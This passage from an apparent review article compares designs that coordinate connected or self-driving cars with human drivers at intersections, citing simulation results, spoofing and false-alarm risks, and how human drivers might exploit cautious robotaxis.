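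The white phase works only if a connected car leads each queue, because a human driver at the front has nobody to follow. If four lanes need a connected leader at the same time, all four will have one by chance only 0.8% of the time when 30% of cars are connected, 24% at 70% and 66% at 90%. White phases that involve fewer lanes would be more common, and may account for much of the gain when few cars are connected.

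A driver who follows the car in front stops judging whether the way is clear. A malicious car leading the queue, or a faulty one that misjudges the crossing order, therefore also endangers the human drivers behind it.

### Robot cars that hold back the rest

Some researchers do without traffic signals and use self-driving cars to regulate human drivers. In *Learning to control and coordinate mixed traffic through robot vehicles* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023), each robot car decides whether to stop or go when it is within 30 metres of the intersection. When it stops, the cars behind it have to stop too.

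A robot car decides whether to go or stop based on its own view of the intersection and on the queues and waiting times on each road, which the robot cars share by radio. It learned to do this by trial and error in simulation. The longer its lane had been waiting, the larger the reward for going and the penalty for stopping, and any conflict with another car also brought a penalty. A fixed rule checks each decision. A robot car may not enter if a car on a conflicting path is inside, and if several robot cars decide to go, the one with the highest combined score for waiting time and queue length goes first.

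Wang and colleagues rebuilt four intersections in Colorado Springs in a simulator, using the city's traffic counts and signal timings. The table shows how average waiting time changed compared with the city's signals.

| Intersection | 50% robot cars | 60% | 70% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 15% longer | about the same | 26% shorter | 42% shorter |
| II | 42% shorter | 49% shorter | 49% shorter | 53% shorter |
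| III | 41% longer | 3% longer | 3% shorter | 22% shorter |
| IV | 16% longer | 8% shorter | 10% shorter | 67% shorter |

At intersection II, robot cars outperformed the traffic signals when they made up only 20% of traffic. At the other intersections, they had to make up 60% to 70%. The measure counts only the time cars stand still within 30 metres of the intersection, which covers about the first six cars in a queue, so it leaves out the time cars further back spend waiting.

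The researchers also switched off the signals partway through a run. Intersection I jammed within 15 minutes without robot cars, but waiting times stayed low and stable when 50% of the cars were robot cars. This suggests a fallback for blackouts that needs no roadside equipment, though the robot cars would need a working radio link and the right software already installed.

The comparison probably exaggerates the danger of having no signals. Simulated human drivers began to jam intersection I at only 200 cars an hour, but real drivers take turns when the lights go out, much as cars do under the protocol of VanMiddlesworth and colleagues, which handled about 1,440 cars an hour on a smaller intersection. For the same reason, Wang and colleagues' finding that 5% robot cars could prevent a jam at 700 cars an hour may be largely due to how badly the simulated drivers managed on their own.

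A sudden drop in working robot cars was harder to handle. When software failures or lost connections turned some of them into ordinary cars, traffic at intersection II stayed stable. At the other three intersections, average waits kept rising unless 90% of cars were robots, but they rose much more slowly than with no robot cars.

The simulator's built-in collision avoidance overrides any unsafe decision, so the study provides no evidence about crashes. Fan (2025) counted collisions in *Analyzing Collision Rates in Large-Scale Mixed Traffic Control via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, using a similar controller on a simulated network of 14 intersections. With 20% robot cars, 1.6% of cars collided when robot cars controlled 12 intersections, and 3.1% collided when they controlled only four and fixed-time signals controlled the rest. With 80% robot cars, the figures were 0.6% and 1.1%.

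These rates are far too high to be realistic. Even a rate of 0.6% means that 47 of 7,897 cars collided in a run of less than 17 minutes. The rates also do not always fall as robot cars take over more intersections. Fan's figures may show which arrangement is safer in that simulator, but they do not predict how often cars would crash on a street.

Conflicts are also common when robot cars are in the minority. In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Mixed Traffic Control* (2025), conflict rates ranged from 15.7% to 23.6% when 40% to 50% of cars were robots. The paper attributes these rates to human behaviour dominating the traffic.

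### Swapping priority only between connected cars

The Ulm researchers behind the T-junction trial found a way to avoid asking anything of human drivers. Mertens and Buchholz (2025), in *Generalized Coordination of Partially Cooperative Urban Traffic*, have a nearby server look for pairs of connected cars that would save time by swapping their right of way. It works in a repeating cycle, five times a second:

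1. Roadside sensors locate every car, and connected cars also report their routes.
2. The server assumes that each human driver will take whichever route causes the most conflict.
3. It tries up to 100 changes to the current set of swaps and predicts the next 12 seconds of traffic under each.
4. It chooses the set that loses the least time and sends each connected car a time window for crossing.
5. If any car refuses, the server cancels the plan for all of them and starts again.

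Human drivers keep their normal priority and don't need to know that other cars are cooperating. In simulations of intersections, roundabouts and a narrowed road, gains became significant when 40% of cars were connected. The method needs pairs of connected cars. When 40% of cars are connected, both cars in a random pair are connected 16% of the time, compared with 1% when 10% of cars are connected.

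The table puts the thresholds side by side.

| Design | Share of connected cars at which it starts to help | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| FCFS-Light | Over 90% | Traffic lights |
| Hybrid reservations | 1% for delay, over 10% for congestion | Traffic lights |
| White phase | 10%, for a small gain | Traffic lights |
| Robot cars that regulate the rest | 20% to 70%, depending on the intersection | A city's actual signal timings |
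| Priority swaps | 40% | Ordinary priority rules, no lights |

All these figures come from simulations. The last row cannot count as beating traffic lights, because the test sites had none.

### False alarms and disguises

Human drivers make attacks harder to detect. NWADE, Kang and colleagues' neighbourhood-watch scheme, compares each car's behaviour with its published plan, but a human-driven car has no plan. The detector could ignore human-driven cars, or predict what they will do and allow a wide margin for error. A malicious car that can pass as human-driven would get the same exemption or margin.

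False alarms from ordinary human driving would also far outnumber real attacks. Suppose half of the 20,000 cars that cross an intersection each day have human drivers, and one in 200 of those does something that looks like an attack, such as running a red light or stopping to drop someone off. The detector would then raise 50 false alarms a day. If two real attackers also cross and the detector catches both, fewer than 4% of alarms are true, not counting the detector's own errors described in the last section.

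An attacker only has to switch off a car's radio to make it pass as human-driven. There is then no certificate to revoke and there are no messages to check. But the car also can't send false messages, so it becomes about as dangerous as a reckless driver. Under Sharon and Stone's protocol, silent cars can at worst cancel the benefit of reservations, leaving the intersection to work like an ordinary one with lights. By contrast, in Chen and colleagues' study of signal control, a single car sending false messages made traffic worse than it would have been without the system.

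A false request is more dangerous than a missing one. Sharon and Stone's claim that their count can never mistake a human driver for a connected car assumes that each request comes from a real car in that lane. Suppose one human-driven car approaches on a green light and an attacker at the roadside sends a request for a car that does not exist. The sensors detect one car and the coordinator has one request, so it concludes that the lane has no human driver. It can then grant a connected car a path across the human driver's, and the two could collide even though both are following the rules.

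An honest car could cause the same error if the coordinator counted its request before the sensors could detect the car. The coordinator could prevent the error in both cases by matching each request to a car at the reported position, much as Dedinsky's version of R2IM does before accepting a request.

Keeping traffic lights makes a wrongful revocation less serious. At a signal-free intersection, an honest car that lost its certificate could not get a reservation and would be stuck. With lights, it can wait for a green as human-driven cars do.

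### Driving among people who know the car will stop

Robotaxis already deal with human drivers at intersections every day, without radio coordination. Waymo's researchers reported in 2025 that, over 56.7 million miles with no human driver, its cars had 96% fewer injury-causing collisions with other vehicles at intersections than human drivers would have had. The cars relied on their own sensors and obeyed ordinary signals and priority rules, so the result is evidence that self-driving cars can safely share ordinary intersections with human drivers, but not about whether they could cross on tightly timed reservations.

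Human drivers may learn to take advantage of careful self-driving cars, since pushing in front of a car is less risky when it gives way more reliably. Suppose a driver saves 3 seconds by pushing in, and a crash or near miss would be as bad as losing an hour. If the other driver fails to give way once in 1,000 times, the expected loss is 3.6 seconds, which is more than the time saved. If a self-driving car fails to give way only once in 100,000 times, the expected loss is 0.036 seconds, so pushing in is worthwhile.

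The selfish car in the simulations of Pruekprasert and colleagues also pushed in successfully, but the other cars avoided it by braking harder than real cars can.

Designs that use self-driving cars to hold back human drivers are particularly vulnerable to drivers who won't wait. In Wang and colleagues' simulation, drivers wait behind a stopped self-driving car. On a real road, some would pull around it, especially if the intersection looked empty, and each one who did would weaken the self-driving cars' control over the queue. The same could happen behind a connected car that stops under a white light.

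Making self-driving cars more assertive would restore some of the deterrent but would also cause more crashes. Enforcement would be safer. A self-driving car already records the cars around it, so it could report drivers who push in. VanMiddlesworth and colleagues proposed a similar deterrent for selfish cars, using spot checks. Cities would have to decide whether they want every robotaxi to monitor traffic for violations.

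### Whether human drivers make failures milder

Human drivers force designers to leave larger gaps, and those gaps also protect cars when something breaks. Dresner and Stone describe the version of their system that allows human drivers as "inherently less dangerous", because near misses are less common and human drivers watch the road instead of trusting a reservation. But in their pile-up simulations, the benefit nearly disappeared once the coordinator refused requests and every car received the alarm. On the smaller intersection, an average of 1.22 cars crashed with 5% human drivers and lighter traffic, compared with 1.36 with no human drivers.

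In the runs with human drivers but no safeguards, connected cars still drove into the wreckage whenever the lights changed and opened a path for them. The lights made the failure less severe only while they kept cars with reservations out of the intersection.

Physical signals also provide a fallback that every driver understands. If a separate controller runs the lights, connected cars can obey them when the computer that grants reservations stops. In FCFS-Light the coordinator controls both the reservations and the lights, so the two would fail together unless engineers separated them. A power cut would also disable the lights, as it did in San Francisco.

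US signal cabinets contain a device that detects conflicting greens. It would help less than it does today, because a hijacked coordinator could leave the lights correct and still grant a connected car a path across traffic that has a green light.

Human-driven cars also need more distance to stop in an emergency, even if every light turns red at once. At 25 metres per second, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 82 metres to stop. A self-driving car that brakes equally hard but reacts to the alarm in a tenth of a second needs about 47 metres. A human driver between 47 and 82 metres from the intersection would therefore still enter it, while a self-driving car at the same distance would stop in time.
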